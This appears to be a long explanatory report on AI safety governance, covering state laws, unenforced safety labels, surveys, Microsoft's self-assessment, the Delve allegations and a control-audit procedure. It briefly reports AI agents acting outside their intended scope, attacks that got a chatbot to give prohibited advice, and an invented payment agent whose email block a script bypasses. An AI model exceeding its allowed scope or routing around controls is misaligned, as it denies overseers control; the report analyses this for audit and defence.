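California's SB 53 requires each of the largest AI developers to publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then to follow that framework. The law doesn't define risk classes of its own. It prohibits these developers from making materially false or misleading statements about their compliance, but protects reasonable statements made in good faith. The state's Attorney General can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation.

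Suppose a developer's framework promises outside testing before the release of any model it classes as "High", and the developer releases such a model without the tests. Before SB 53, critics could publicise the broken promise, and a lawyer might have tried to argue that it deceived consumers. Now the Attorney General can sue the developer for not following its own framework. The risk level therefore has a legal consequence that the developer did not choose, which is why the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex concerned the law as well as OpenAI's reputation.

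The developer still writes the promise, and a vague promise is harder to sue over, so the law gives cautious lawyers a reason to prefer vague wording. A developer may also change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The public can then compare the two versions.

From 1 January 2027, New York's RAISE Act will require AI developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. California allows 15 days for most incidents. New York's fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Covered developers must also file a disclosure statement with the state, which will give officials a list of companies and let them quickly check which have published a framework. New York City could not check employers this way under Local Law 144.

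States have a much harder time learning whether a developer follows its framework internally. Incident reports help only if the developer recognises an incident and reports it. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers or violations, since they may be the only people who know that a promised safeguard is missing. Illinois will go further in 2028 by requiring annual independent audits of large developers.

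## How unenforced labels create false assurance

Regulators and customers who can't see inside a company have to rely on what it publishes, and its own managers often rely on a dashboard or configuration file in the same way. If a label leads any of these people to believe in a safeguard that doesn't exist, they have false assurance, or confidence that the evidence doesn't justify.

An unenforced label might even be worse than no label at all. The argument for this has four steps:

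1. People who read the label take it as evidence that the control exists.
2. The label is about as likely to appear on a system without the control as on one with it.
3. People who believe in the control relax their other precautions.
4. The system is therefore riskier than it would be without the label.

Suppose a company's email agent has the label `human_oversight: required`, but no program holds messages for a reviewer. A manager who used to read a sample of sent messages every Friday sees the label, assumes that someone already approves each message, and stops reading them. The company then loses its only human review, which had some chance of catching a harmful message.

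The first two steps alone make the manager's confidence unjustified. The label does harm only if it also makes the manager less careful, and this is the least supported part of the argument.

### Who trusts a label

Surveys suggest that many executives treat written policies as protection. Shadow AI Watch (2026) reports that 82% of executives surveyed by Gravitee, which sells software for managing AI agents, were confident their policies could protect against misuse of agents. This comes fairly close to showing that people take a label as evidence of a control. But some of those executives may have had working controls behind their policies, which would make their confidence reasonable.

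In another survey, Enterprise Management Associates questioned 202 technology and security leaders for the security company Cequence. TechInformed reported that 94% were very or somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 33% said that new agents received only the access their task required. So at least 61% were confident without reporting that they limited new agents' access in this way. Agents had acted outside their intended scope at 65% of the companies, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*.

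Osterman Research's *The State of AI 2026* (2026), which the software company AvePoint commissioned, found that more than four in five organisations were confident that they could prevent unauthorised access to data through AI. Yet up to 72% of the confident organisations had suffered such an incident in the past year. To tell whether they were any safer than the others, one would also need the incident rate among organisations that weren't confident.

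Senior readers may also struggle to tell whether a declared safeguard suits the risk. The accounting and consulting firm EY (2025) asked executives to identify the right controls for five AI risks, and on average only 12% answered correctly. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%.

Many executives, however, don't treat a policy as proof that anyone follows it. Axios' *The work AI boom is outrunning oversight* (2026) reports that nearly eight in ten executives surveyed by the advisory firm Grant Thornton said their company couldn't pass an audit of its AI governance. KESQ's *79% of company execs say employees work around their AI governance policies* (2026) also reports that 91% of executives said their organisations had such policies.

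But executives know more about their own companies than customers or regulators do. They can also distrust their company's AI governance overall and still believe a particular line in a configuration file. Microsoft seems to expect some users to be misled by a label, since it plans to change the dashboard that shows "governed" for agents with no rules loaded. Some readers probably trust labels too much, especially those who can't inspect the system.

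### How much a label should change a reader's mind

The value of a label as evidence depends on how often it appears on systems with the control and on systems without it. Write C for "the control exists" and L for "the label is present". Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability, gives:

```
P(C | L) = P(L | C) × P(C) / [P(L | C) × P(C) + P(L | not C) × P(not C)]
```

In an illustrative group of 200 AI systems, 100 have the control. A reader who knows only this should be 50% confident that any given system has it. The label appears on 95 of the systems with the control and 90 of those without it. Of the 185 labelled systems, 95 have the control, so seeing the label should raise the reader's confidence to only about 51%.

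Suppose an engineer tests each system by sending it a request that the control should stop. 95 systems with the control pass, and 5 without it pass by accident. Of the 100 that pass, 95 have the control, so a pass should raise the reader's confidence that a system has the control to 95%.

The same rates give these results for readers who start out more or less confident:

| Starting confidence | After seeing the label | After a passed test |
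|---|---|---|
| 20% | 21% | 83% |
| 50% | 51% | 95% |
| 80% | 81% | 99% |

In the last row, the labels are usually accurate but give the reader almost no help in identifying which systems have the control. About 81% of the labelled systems have it, but so do 80% of all the systems. A company that found most of its labels accurate could easily overestimate how useful they were.

In this example, a missing label is more informative than a present one. Of the original 200 systems, 15 have no label, and 5 of those have the control, so a reader's confidence that a system has the control should fall from 50% to 33% when the label is missing. A reviewer therefore has reason to ask about a missing label, even if a label would have been weak evidence of the control.

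Adding labels helps less than it seems to. Ten labels with the same rates would together raise confidence from 50% to 63%, but only if each label gave independent evidence. If a developer copied all ten from one template, the other nine would add almost nothing to the first.

Some real labels are much better evidence than the one in the example. A developer who marks a tool as read-only has probably thought about what it does, and an honest developer would rarely put that label on a tool that deletes files, though an attacker would whenever it helped. Labels are more likely to be nearly as common without the control when they come with a template, or when a customer or regulator expects to see them, because a developer can include them without checking anything.

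### EY's survey of companies with AI policies

A survey of large companies makes it possible to do a similar calculation with real figures. EY questioned 202 senior AI decision-makers at US public companies with at least $1 billion in annual revenue. EY (2026) announced on 15 September that companies' processes and controls weren't keeping pace with their use of AI, and Jackson and McLain (2026), in *AI governance has entered its next phase*, presented the results as a "confidence gap". Neely (2026), in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*, lists the main figures:

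| Finding | Share |
|---|---|
| Have a formal AI governance policy | 98% |
| Cannot detect unauthorised AI agents in their own systems | 26% |
| Bypassed governance at some point to meet a deadline | 47% |
| Have had an AI incident with material negative effects | 36% |

If the first two percentages cover the same companies, at least 24% of them had a policy but couldn't detect unauthorised agents. So of the 26% that couldn't detect them, at least 92% had a policy, close to the invented figure of 90% above.

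An outsider could learn very little about this ability from the policy. If the other 74% of companies could all detect unauthorised agents, an outsider could be 74% confident that any given company had the ability. Learning that the company had a policy would raise that confidence most if every company without a policy lacked the ability. Even then, 74 of every 98 companies with a policy would have the ability, so the outsider's confidence would rise only to about 76%.

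EY's findings are good evidence that an AI policy alone is a poor sign that a company has a particular control. They are weaker evidence about more specific labels, because a general policy may not claim that the company can detect unauthorised agents. The companies also reported on themselves, and EY sells advice on the problems it found.

### Why the paperwork and the practice differ

The sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan offered an explanation for why a policy can be nearly universal when the matching controls are not. Their 1977 paper, *Institutionalized Organizations*, argues that organisations adopt many of their offices, procedures and policies because outsiders expect them. These formal structures bring legitimacy and money whether or not they improve the work. Because they can also interfere with the work, organisations separate them from what staff do every day, a practice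 Meyer and Rowan called decoupling.

An AI supplier might add a risk label only to satisfy a customer. Suppose a large customer sends a questionnaire that asks whether the supplier classifies its agents by risk. An engineer can add a `risk_class` field to every agent in an afternoon, and the supplier can then truthfully answer yes. Making the agents wait for approval when the field is "high" would take longer and slow down the product, and the supplier can get the contract without it because the questionnaire doesn't ask about it.

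Meyer and Rowan also argued that decoupled organisations avoid close inspection, because it would expose the difference between the structure and the work. They rely on confidence and good faith instead. This can happen without anyone lying, because the person who fills in the questionnaire may sincerely believe that another team uses the field.

Several survey results are consistent with this. KESQ reports that 91% of executives said they had policies and 79% said employees worked around them. In March, EY (2026) reported that 45% of technology executives had seen a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the past year because employees used unauthorised AI tools. EY's *AI adoption outpaces governance as risk awareness among the C-suite remains low* (2025) found that nearly three-quarters of companies had built AI into initiatives across the organisation, but only a third had responsible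 controls for their current AI models.

These figures don't prove decoupling, though. Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, describes the 47% in EY's survey as companies that bypassed their processes to deploy AI faster. A company that did this once, under pressure, may follow its process the rest of the time. Meyer and Rowan's theory concerns companies whose work stays separate from their processes for years. To distinguish the two cases, a survey would have to measure how often each company bypassed its process.

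### Microsoft's self-assessment

Compliance documents often combine many claims about controls into one score. Microsoft's *ATF Conformance Assessment* (2026) compares version 3.1.0 of its Agent Governance Toolkit with the Agentic Trust Framework's 25 requirements for AI agents. In April 2026 Microsoft reported "25/25 requirements addressed", with 18 fully met and 7 partially met.

The detailed list contains only six partial items:

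| Requirement | What is missing |
|---|---|
| Purpose declaration | A single format for an agent's purpose, required when the agent is created |
| Action attribution | Consistent names for the field that identifies the agent |
| Behavioural baseline | Storage that keeps the baseline between sessions |
| Protection of personal data | Detection by more than text patterns |
| Data lineage | A record of where datasets came from |
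| Graceful degradation | One controller to coordinate how agents lose privileges |

Microsoft's counts of requirements not fully met across the five parts of the framework also add up to six, so the headline should give 19 as fully met. The seventh item may be the .NET toolkit's fallback to HMAC, a gap that the summary table lists without a requirement number. HMAC uses the same secret key to create and check a signature, so anyone able to check an agent's signature could also forge one. This gap would fit the requirement on binding agents to cryptographic credentials, but Microsoft marks that requirement as fully met. Microsoft also rates data lineage as partially met in one place and as met in another.

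These mistakes are small, and the first makes the toolkit look slightly worse than the list does. The word "addressed" matters more because it includes partial items, so the score would still have been 25 out of 25 if every requirement had been only partially met. A buyer who sees only the score learns just that Microsoft found something to list for each requirement.

Microsoft's evidence is mostly file locations. For the requirement that operators can shut an agent down, for example, it cites the file `kill_switch.py` and the function `KillSwitch.kill()`. This is better than a bare assertion, because a reader can open the file and see whether the code exists. But the file would be in the same place even if the function failed to stop an agent in a particular company's deployment. As evidence that the control works, the location has the same weakness as the label in the numerical example.

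Some of the cited items are themselves labels or templates. The evidence for purpose declaration includes the `intended_use` field of a model card, and a sample policy for European data protection law serves as evidence for two requirements. For graceful degradation, Microsoft cites a fallback called `NoOpPolicyEvaluator`. In programming, a "no-op" is an operation that does nothing, but the file name doesn't show whether this evaluator refuses requests or lets them all through, so a customer should check.

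Microsoft deserves credit for the disclaimer at the top, which says the document is an internal self-assessment, not a certification or an outside audit, and tells organisations to do their own assessments with qualified auditors. The document also lists a recommended fix for every gap. A customer who reads all of it should get a fair idea of what it can establish. But a salesperson or a busy manager might copy "25/25" into a slide without the disclaimer.

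### The allegations against Delve

Many buyers want more than a supplier's own assessment, so they ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor examines how a company protects its customers' data. This should be much better evidence than a label, because an honest auditor will record a missing control. In March 2026, an anonymous writer on Substack alleged that this safeguard had failed at Delve, a startup that sold software for obtaining SOC 2 reports.

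Inc.'s *The Delve scandal* summarises accusations that Delve produced identical audit reports, fabricated evidence of security controls and sent certification work to unaccredited firms overseas. WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker* repeats the claim that 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error.

Delve disputes the accusations. According to Infinity Compliance, Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates, and its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated". In a 4 April statement, also reported by Infinity Compliance, Delve said that ongoing cybersecurity and forensic investigations had kept it from commenting earlier.

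The best-documented consequence is Delve's departure from Y Combinator, the startup accelerator that had backed it. According to Hills, who described the allegations as still contested, Y Combinator's chief executive, Garry Tan, confirmed that the accelerator had asked Delve to leave because trust had broken down. That isn't a finding of fraud, and TBPN Digest's *Anonymous Substack accuses Delve of fabricating SOC 2 and HIPAA compliance audits* (2026) noted on 20 March that nobody had reported a formal investigation or enforcement action. WeMoral mentions a later class action, but its claims are also only allegations until a court rules on them.

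Sources disagree on whether the AI company Lovable was a Delve customer. Inc. lists it among the clients that announced a move to rival platforms, while Infinity Compliance reports that Lovable said it was not a customer.

Genuine audits written from one template would share most of their wording, including the template's typing errors, so the similarity of the reports is weaker evidence than it may seem. Identical test results from companies with different systems would be much harder to explain. If the accusations are false, Delve's customers got ordinary audits quickly. If they are true, a company without the controls could get a Delve report about as easily as a company with them, and the report would have given little more assurance than a label.

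### Tools that measure the wrong thing

A test doesn't help much if systems without the control also pass it. *Risky Analysis* (Kaye and Dixon, 2023), a World Privacy Forum report, examined this problem in 18 tools that governments and international organisations used to assess AI systems. Of these tools, 38% included what the report called "faulty fixes", according to VentureBeat's *Many AI governance tools include faulty AI fixes, report finds*. Some of these methods for measuring fairness or explaining a system's decisions were unsuitable outside the use researchers designed them for.

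An official might apply a fairness measure designed for one kind of decision to a different kind, get a good score and approve the system. If 90% of unfair systems would also have passed, the score is no stronger evidence of fairness than the label in the earlier example. But it is more convincing than a line in a profile, because the official got it by running a program.

In later comments to NIST, the World Privacy Forum warned that weak governance tools "can create a false sense of confidence". Its review is good evidence that official tools had flaws in 2023, but it didn't study the people who used them, so the warning about confidence is a plausible inference. Some of the tools have probably changed since then.

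### Whether readers relax their precautions

In *Probative blindness and false assurance about safety* (2017), Drew Rae and Rob Alexander use the term "probative blindness" for safety activities that give people confidence but reveal little about the real dangers. "Probative" means useful as proof. Competent, sincere people may fill in the hazard log, hold the review and sign the form, and feel safer as a result, even though none of those steps could have uncovered the hazard.

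One practical way to detect false assurance is to check whether a review or label ever reveals a problem. Neely suggests asking when an assurance review last changed a deployment decision. In EY's survey, 92% of organisations that put their AI deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and the reviews changed deployment decisions. EY sells such reviews, and the figure doesn't show how serious the problems were. Still, a review that often finds problems gives readers a reason to believe a clean result, which they don't have for a field that reads `human_oversight: required` on every agent, every year.

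The Royal Air Force lost a Nimrod aircraft after a failure of this kind. The aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The air force already had a safety case meant to cover the aircraft's hazards. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as a paperwork exercise. It concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss.

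The Nimrod case strongly supports the idea that confidence can make people less careful. It supports the argument about labels less directly, because that argument requires a poor document to cause misplaced confidence. In the Nimrod case, the misplaced confidence came mainly from the aircraft's decades of service and led to a poor document.

A recent survey by EY and Oxford Economics offers some evidence from AI. It covered 1,754 senior leaders in business and government, as EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* reports. Only 6% said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. These organisations were more willing than others to let agents act without prior human approval:

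| | Organisations reporting full controls | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Willing to let agents handle financial transactions without prior approval | 54% | 33% |
| Willing to let agents handle regulatory filings without prior approval | 46% | 24% |
| Had prevented every incorrect agent action from taking effect, among those that had seen one | 77% | 62% |

The first two rows fit the idea that people who believe in a control give up other precautions. Believing in monitoring that doesn't exist should make approval seem just as unnecessary to a manager. But the last row suggests that many of these organisations had good reason to relax. The 6% is only about 105 respondents, who judged their own controls. Adventurous companies might also both buy more monitoring and give their agents more freedom, without one causing the other. The survey also asked about controls rather than labels.

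People drop precautions for other reasons too. The 47% of companies in the smaller EY survey that bypassed their governance did so to save time, and they might have done the same without any labels. In the earlier example, the manager might have stopped reading messages on Fridays because of a new project, and mentioned the label only when someone asked.

Some labels could make people more careful. A reviewer who sees `risk_class: high` beside a message may take it as a warning and read the message more closely, although no program requires this. But a label that declares a safeguard, such as `human_oversight: required`, suggests that someone else has dealt with the danger. The argument that unenforced labels create false assurance is therefore more plausible for these labels, and for risk classes set to "low".

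An experiment could show better than surveys whether unenforced labels make reviewers less careful. Researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same messages, show only one group a label stating that an automatic check had already run, and count how many harmful messages each group let through. Psychologists have found that people sometimes monitor real automation poorly once they trust it. It is reasonable to expect a label to have a similar effect, but the surveys of AI governance don't measure its size.

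### When the label raises the overall risk

Even if people do relax, a label in the model's prompt might reduce harm by leading the agent to attempt fewer harmful actions. To find the overall effect, one has to multiply the number of attempts by the share that people fail to catch:

```
harm that gets through = harmful attempts × share missed
```

As an invented example, suppose an email agent writes 20 harmful messages a month and careful reviewers miss 20% of them. The company adds the label `no_personal_data: true`. The reviewers then trust the agent more and miss 50%.

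| Situation | Harmful attempts | Share missed | Harmful messages sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 20 | 20% | 4 |
| Label that neither a program nor the model reads | 20 | 50% | 10 |
| Label that the model sometimes follows | 12 | 50% | 6 |
| Label that the model usually follows | 6 | 50% | 3 |

If the label has no effect on the agent, any relaxation by the reviewers makes things worse. If the model reads the label, the company is better off whenever harmful attempts fall below 8. The advisory contract in the KPMG Korea pilot halved a coding agent's serious defects. By the same arithmetic, such a contract would still reduce the defects that reach users as long as reviewers became less than twice as likely to miss each one.

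The comparison also depends on what the company would have done without the label. Someone might have noticed the missing field, asked about oversight and built a review step, in which case the label did harm by hiding the gap. But perhaps nobody would have thought about oversight, and the agent would have run with the same lack of control and no written reminder that it needed review.

### Labels as a first step

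The best defence of unenforced labels is that most controls have to be defined in words before they can be enforced. An engine can't hold back messages from high-risk agents until someone has decided which agents are high-risk. InfoQ's *Microsoft Moves AI Governance from Policy to Runtime Enforcement* (2026) describes an architecture with four functions: policy, control, visibility and proof. A company that has written a policy and labelled its agents has begun the first, and it would be odd to call the company less safe because it hasn't finished the other three.

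Labels also help people coordinate. Lawyers, engineers and managers can use `risk_class` to refer to the same group of agents, even if no engine reads it. Companies that set out their principles also seem to do better. In an EY survey of nearly 1,000 executives, companies with a defined set of responsible AI principles reported 30% fewer risks than less prepared companies, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

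Some researchers defend promises that an organisation doesn't yet keep. In *CSR as aspirational talk* (2013), Lars Thøger Christensen, Mette Morsing and Ole Thyssen argued that a gap between what companies say about social responsibility and what they do can lead to improvement. Once a company has announced an ideal, its employees and critics can hold it to that ideal. The Midas Project could challenge OpenAI's handling of GPT-5.3-Codex because OpenAI had published a framework.

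This is a strong case for having labels, and deleting every unenforced one would be a mistake. The 30% figure adds little support, since careful companies are likely both to write principles and to build controls. But the points about order and coordination don't depend on that figure.

The defence is much weaker for a label that presents a plan as a fact. A team can coordinate just as well around "human oversight planned for March" as around "human oversight: required", and readers of the first are much less likely to assume that a reviewer is already at work. The need for a first step also doesn't justify a label that has sat in a file for three years without anyone beginning the second. EconoTimes reports that in the survey of 202 companies, 49% of those using AI agents hadn't adapted their governance to them. Those companies may be moving toward better controls, but having a policy doesn't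 show that they are.

A misleading label can also cause poor coordination between teams. Suppose a security team and a product team both read `human_oversight: required`, and each assumes that the other reviews the agent's messages. Neither assigns a reviewer, whereas without the label one of them might have asked who was responsible for the review.

The courts may give companies a stronger reason to keep their descriptions accurate. On 23 November 2026, Oregon and Virginia announced separate consumer-protection lawsuits against SpaceX, X Corp. and the former xAI companies behind the chatbot Grok. *Oregon and Virginia sue SpaceX over what Grok's makers said about safety* (Robinson, 2026) reports that the states allege the companies told users their safeguards were effective while Grok produced sexualised images of children and of adults who had not consented. Virginia's case rests entirely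 on alleged misrepresentation and concealment, while Oregon also challenges how the companies designed the product. The companies may defeat these claims. If the states win on misrepresentation, other companies will have to consider the legal risk of describing a safeguard they can't show works.

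## Auditing declared controls against implemented ones

A declared control is a safeguard listed in a document or on a label or dashboard. An implemented control is one that a test or record shows operating in the running system. A company that wants to describe its safeguards accurately has to use such tests or records to find out which declared controls are implemented, because its policy files show only what it has declared.

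### Design and operation

Auditors check a control's design, to see whether it would prevent the harm if it worked as described. They also check its operation, to see whether it works that way from day to day.

Suppose a company requires a person to approve every email that an AI agent sends to outsiders. If the approval screen gives the reviewer five seconds and then sends the message anyway, the control is badly designed, even if it runs perfectly. If the screen waits for an answer but an engineer turned it off in March, the failure is in operation, not design.

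SOC 2 reports, like those in the Delve dispute, come in two types. In a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls were suitably designed on a particular date. A Type II report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, usually three to twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests and their results. For the email rule, a Type I auditor might read the approval procedure and check the screen's settings. A Type II auditor might also pick 40 of the emails the agent sent during the year and look for an approval of each one.

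A Type II report is much better evidence, but it can still miss a failure. If the screen was off for one week of the year and the agent sent emails at a steady rate, about 2% of them had no approval. A random sample of 40 would include none of the unapproved emails about 46% of the time. The company also writes the description of controls that the auditor examines, so a label such as `human_approval: required` may not be in the report. A buyer who cares about that label should look for it by name in the report.

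### Examining, interviewing and testing

NIST's guide to assessing security and privacy controls, SP 800-53A, describes three methods. An assessor can examine documents, settings, code and records; interview the people involved; or test a control by running it under set conditions and comparing the result with the expected one.

| Method | What an auditor can learn about a label | What remains unknown |
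|---|---|---|
| Examine | Where the label appears, which programs mention it and which settings apply | Whether the running system uses the code and settings that the auditor read |
| Interview | Who reads the label, what they do about it and who is responsible | Whether they do it every time |
| Test | What happens to a particular request when the label has a particular value | What happens to requests that nobody tried |

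Examining the code is the quickest way to find labels that nothing reads. If an engineer searches all of a company's code for `data_retention` and finds it only in the policy file, probably nothing reads the label. The search isn't conclusive, because a program may load every field in the file and pass them all to a policy engine without naming any of them.

Interviews are best for finding human readers, who don't appear in the code. Interviews can also reveal that two teams each believe the other reviews an agent's messages. But a manager may describe the process as it was meant to work, so an auditor should follow an interview with a test where possible.

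### An audit procedure

An auditor can combine the three methods in six steps:

1. List every label worded as a rule or limit. Leave out descriptions such as the owner's name, but include a risk class if a company document attaches a consequence to it.
2. Find the program or person that reads each label. Search the code, ask the staff, and note which release is running and whether the policy engine is in audit-only mode.
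3. Send requests that the label should stop, along with a similar request that it should allow. Try the usual route, then others, such as a script. Try again with the policy engine switched off.
4. Change the label, leave everything else alone and replay the same requests. This is the substitution test.
5. Compare the engine's recorded decisions with what happened, using records from another system, such as the mail server or the bank.
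6. Repeat the tests after each release, and after any change to the model, its prompts, its data or the engine's settings.

Step 3 includes a permitted request because a broken system may refuse everything, and an auditor who sent only forbidden requests would give it a perfect score.

Step 4 is risky on a live system because a changed label could let a real payment through. The auditor can use a test copy, but its settings may differ. For example, the engine might block violations in the copy but only log them in production. A few harmless requests on the live system, such as an oversized payment to the company's own account, can reveal such a difference.

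### Ten labels on one agent

As an invented example, a company has an agent that pays suppliers' invoices. Its policy file contains ten labels that an auditor would put on the list:

```
risk_class: high
human_approval: required
payment_limit: 500
allowed_tools: [read_invoice, pay_invoice, update_supplier,
                send_email, run_script]
external_email: blocked
supplier_records: read-only
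bank_details_in_email: blocked
new_supplier_check: required
data_retention: 24h
training_use: prohibited
```

The risk class is on the list because the company's handbook forbids high-risk agents to run at weekends. The auditor gets these results:

| Label | Test | Result | After changing the label | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `payment_limit` | Pay €500 and €501, both with approval | Gateway paid the first and refused the second | At 600, gateway paid €501 | Enforced |
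| `human_approval` | Pay €300 without approval | Payment was still waiting a day later | At "optional", payment went out | Enforced |
| `allowed_tools` | Call `delete_supplier` | Gateway refused | With the tool on the list, the call ran | Enforced |
| `external_email` | Email an outsider, first with the email tool and then with a script | Tool refused; script sent the email | At "allowed", both sent it | Enforced for the email tool only |
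| `supplier_records` | Change a supplier's address | Change went through; engine logged a violation | Change went through; no violation logged | Audit-only |
| `bank_details_in_email` | Email an account number to a colleague | Email went out; engine logged a violation | Email went out; no violation logged | Audit-only |
| `new_supplier_check` | Submit invoices from three invented suppliers | Clerk phoned to check two of them | At "optional", clerk checked none | Human-read |
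| `risk_class` | Start the agent on a Saturday | Agent started | At "low", agent started | Unread |
| `data_retention` | Look for a test file after 25 hours | File was still there | At 1h, file was still there after two hours | Unread |
| `training_use` | None possible | | | Unread |

Only three of this agent's ten labels are enforced without exception, but a dashboard that counted declared controls would show ten out of ten. Scripts can't bypass those three either, because only the gateway has the passwords for the bank and the supplier database, and it refuses every call when the policy engine is off.

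The auditor would have missed the problem with external email if they had read only the engine's log, which contains one refused message and nothing about the script. The mail server's log contains the message that the script sent. The company could fix the problem by blocking the script's access to the mail server, without changing the label.

"Unread" here means that no decision depends on the label. The risk class appears on a dashboard, but nothing stops the agent on a Saturday. The company's program for deleting old files uses its own 30-day setting and never reads `data_retention`. The training label may well be true, because the company's contract with its model supplier forbids training on the company's data. An auditor can read that contract but can't test what the supplier does with the data, and changing the label wouldn't change the contract.

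The clerk's result is the hardest to interpret. The label affects what the clerk does, since the checks stopped when it changed, but one of the three invented suppliers still got through. That is enough for the auditor to reject any claim that the company checks every new supplier, but three invoices are far too few to estimate how often the clerk misses an invented supplier.

### How many tests are enough

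Suppose a control fails to stop a forbidden request with probability p, and an auditor runs n independent tests. The chance of seeing no failures is

```
P(no failures) = (1 − p)^n
```

A control that lets through 5% of forbidden requests would get a perfect score on a 60-test audit about 4.6% of the time (0.95^60). At the usual 95% confidence level, an auditor can rule out any failure rate that would give a perfect score less than 5% of the time. After 60 clean tests, that excludes rates above about 4.9%, but a rate of 4% is still quite possible.

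| Tests with no failures | Failure rates the auditor can rule out |
|---|---|
| 10 | above 26% |
| 60 | above 4.9% |
| 300 | above 1% |
| 3,000 | above 0.1% |

If a control passes every test, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests. Testing more controls makes it more likely that a faulty one will pass every test by chance. If ten controls each fail 5% of the time and the auditor tests each one 60 times, there is a 38% chance that at least one passes every test.

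A single failure refutes a claim that a control always blocks something, however many requests the control has stopped. It is much weaker evidence of how often the control fails, because one failure in 60 tests is compatible with a failure rate from a small fraction of 1% to nearly 8%.

These calculations assume independent tests. A rule engine will normally give the same answer to the same request every time, so testing one request 60 times reveals little more than testing it once. It tends to fail on particular kinds of request, such as those with a missing field, so an auditor will learn more from ten different kinds than from 60 copies of one. Repetition is more useful for a control whose answers vary, such as a second model acting as judge or a reviewer who gets tired.

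The choice of test requests can matter more than their number. *Governance-as-Code* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a safety filter on a system that writes marketing text. The filter blocked 99.2% of openly harmful outputs but let through 34% of 150 claims designed to be technically true yet deceptive. Either figure alone would be misleading, and neither is the failure rate customers would experience, which depends on how often the system writes each kind of text.

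### Audits of two AI systems

Paul and Nandy compared a company's documentation of two AI systems with the findings of an expert audit. One system generated 3,500 marketing items a day. The other was a chatbot that gave advice in a regulated field and answered 12,000 questions a day. Lawyers and engineers checked both by hand against the EU AI Act and found eight problems with the chatbot and four with the marketing generator. None of these problems appeared in the existing fact sheet or model cards.

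One of the generator's problems was a declared control that had not been implemented. Its model card included a note that the system generated content, but the content itself had no machine-readable mark. Paul and Nandy don't fault model cards for this, but their result is a reason not to treat a card as an audit.

The chatbot also shows why an auditor should repeat the tests. Its team rebuilt its document collection three times in six weeks, and the chatbot's rate of false statements on a fixed set of 500 questions rose from 3.2% to 7.1%. The team also edited the prompt templates three times in eight weeks. Version control recorded every edit, but none led to a compliance review. The team audited the chatbot only once a quarter, so all these changes could have happened between two audits.

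Staff read about 50 of the chatbot's answers a day. Paul and Nandy criticise this sample as only 0.4% of the total, although the number of answers matters much more than the percentage. If 5% of all answers were bad, a random 50 would include at least one bad answer 92% of the time. But 50 is far too few to detect a gradual decline. At the two error rates above, a reviewer would expect 1.6 bad answers a day before the rebuilds and 3.6 afterwards, and chance could easily produce that difference on a single day.

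Paul and Nandy then ran 43 automated checks, written partly in Rego. The checks reproduced all twelve findings and cut the work on the chatbot from 72 hours to 18, including 14 that people spent reviewing the failures. With that much time saved, a company could repeat the audit much more often. However, the study covers only two systems, and comparing the checks with the experts' findings can't reveal problems that both missed.

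Some of the automated checks also establish less than others. The attacks on the chatbot tested its behaviour, and 8% of them got it to give prohibited advice. Another check confirms only that the supplier of the underlying model has published a machine-readable summary of its training data, so a false summary would pass. Paul and Nandy say the main risk of their method is misplaced confidence, because a pass covers only the criteria written into the checks.

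### A defence contractor's score

A legal case outside AI gives an unusually exact measure of the gap between declared and implemented controls. US defence contractors report a score, from −203 to 110, for how fully they have implemented a list of NIST cybersecurity controls. In January 2021 MORSECORP, a contractor in Massachusetts, reported 104.

In July 2022 a cybersecurity consultant told MORSECORP that its score was −142, according to the Department of Justice's *Defense Contractor MORSECORP Inc. Agrees to Pay $4.6 Million*. That was 246 points below the score the company had reported, on a 313-point scale. Alston & Bird's *DOJ Settles False Claims Act Case with MORSECORP over Cybersecurity Program* reports that the company had implemented only 22% of the controls. Some of the gap could reflect changes during the 18 months between the two scores, but MORSECORP admitted that it had not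 fully implemented the controls at any point from January 2018 to February 2023.

MORSECORP left its score of 104 in the government's system until June 2023, eleven months after the consultant's warning and three months after the government served it with a subpoena. In March 2025 it agreed to pay $4.6 million to settle allegations under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover money from companies that knowingly submit false claims for payment. A whistleblower started the case and received $851,000. Crowell & Moring's *For Better or MORSE* (2025) calls the settlement the first under the Act based on a defence contractor's failure to update its own score promptly after an outside assessment produced a lower one.

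One contractor's case doesn't show how common such gaps are, and the lower score came from a consultant rather than a government assessor. Still, the company had paid for an accurate assessment and knew the result, yet the wrong score stayed in an official system until someone outside the company forced a correction. An AI operator could likewise commission an audit and ignore it, so a customer should ask whether an audit took place and what the operator changed afterwards.

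### Evaluators inside AI companies

A customer can't run the six-step procedure on an AI developer's internal controls. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model isn't enough either, because many risks depend on the procedures and controls around it. Its examples include whether a company's monitors cover all of its deployments and how the company responds to concerning behaviour. Apollo tests models for deception and now does embedded work itself, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But an outsider with only the model can't check the monitors' coverage or the company's response.

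Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, was getting "employee-like access". The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices and use company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic can't veto the team's published conclusions but can require some redactions.

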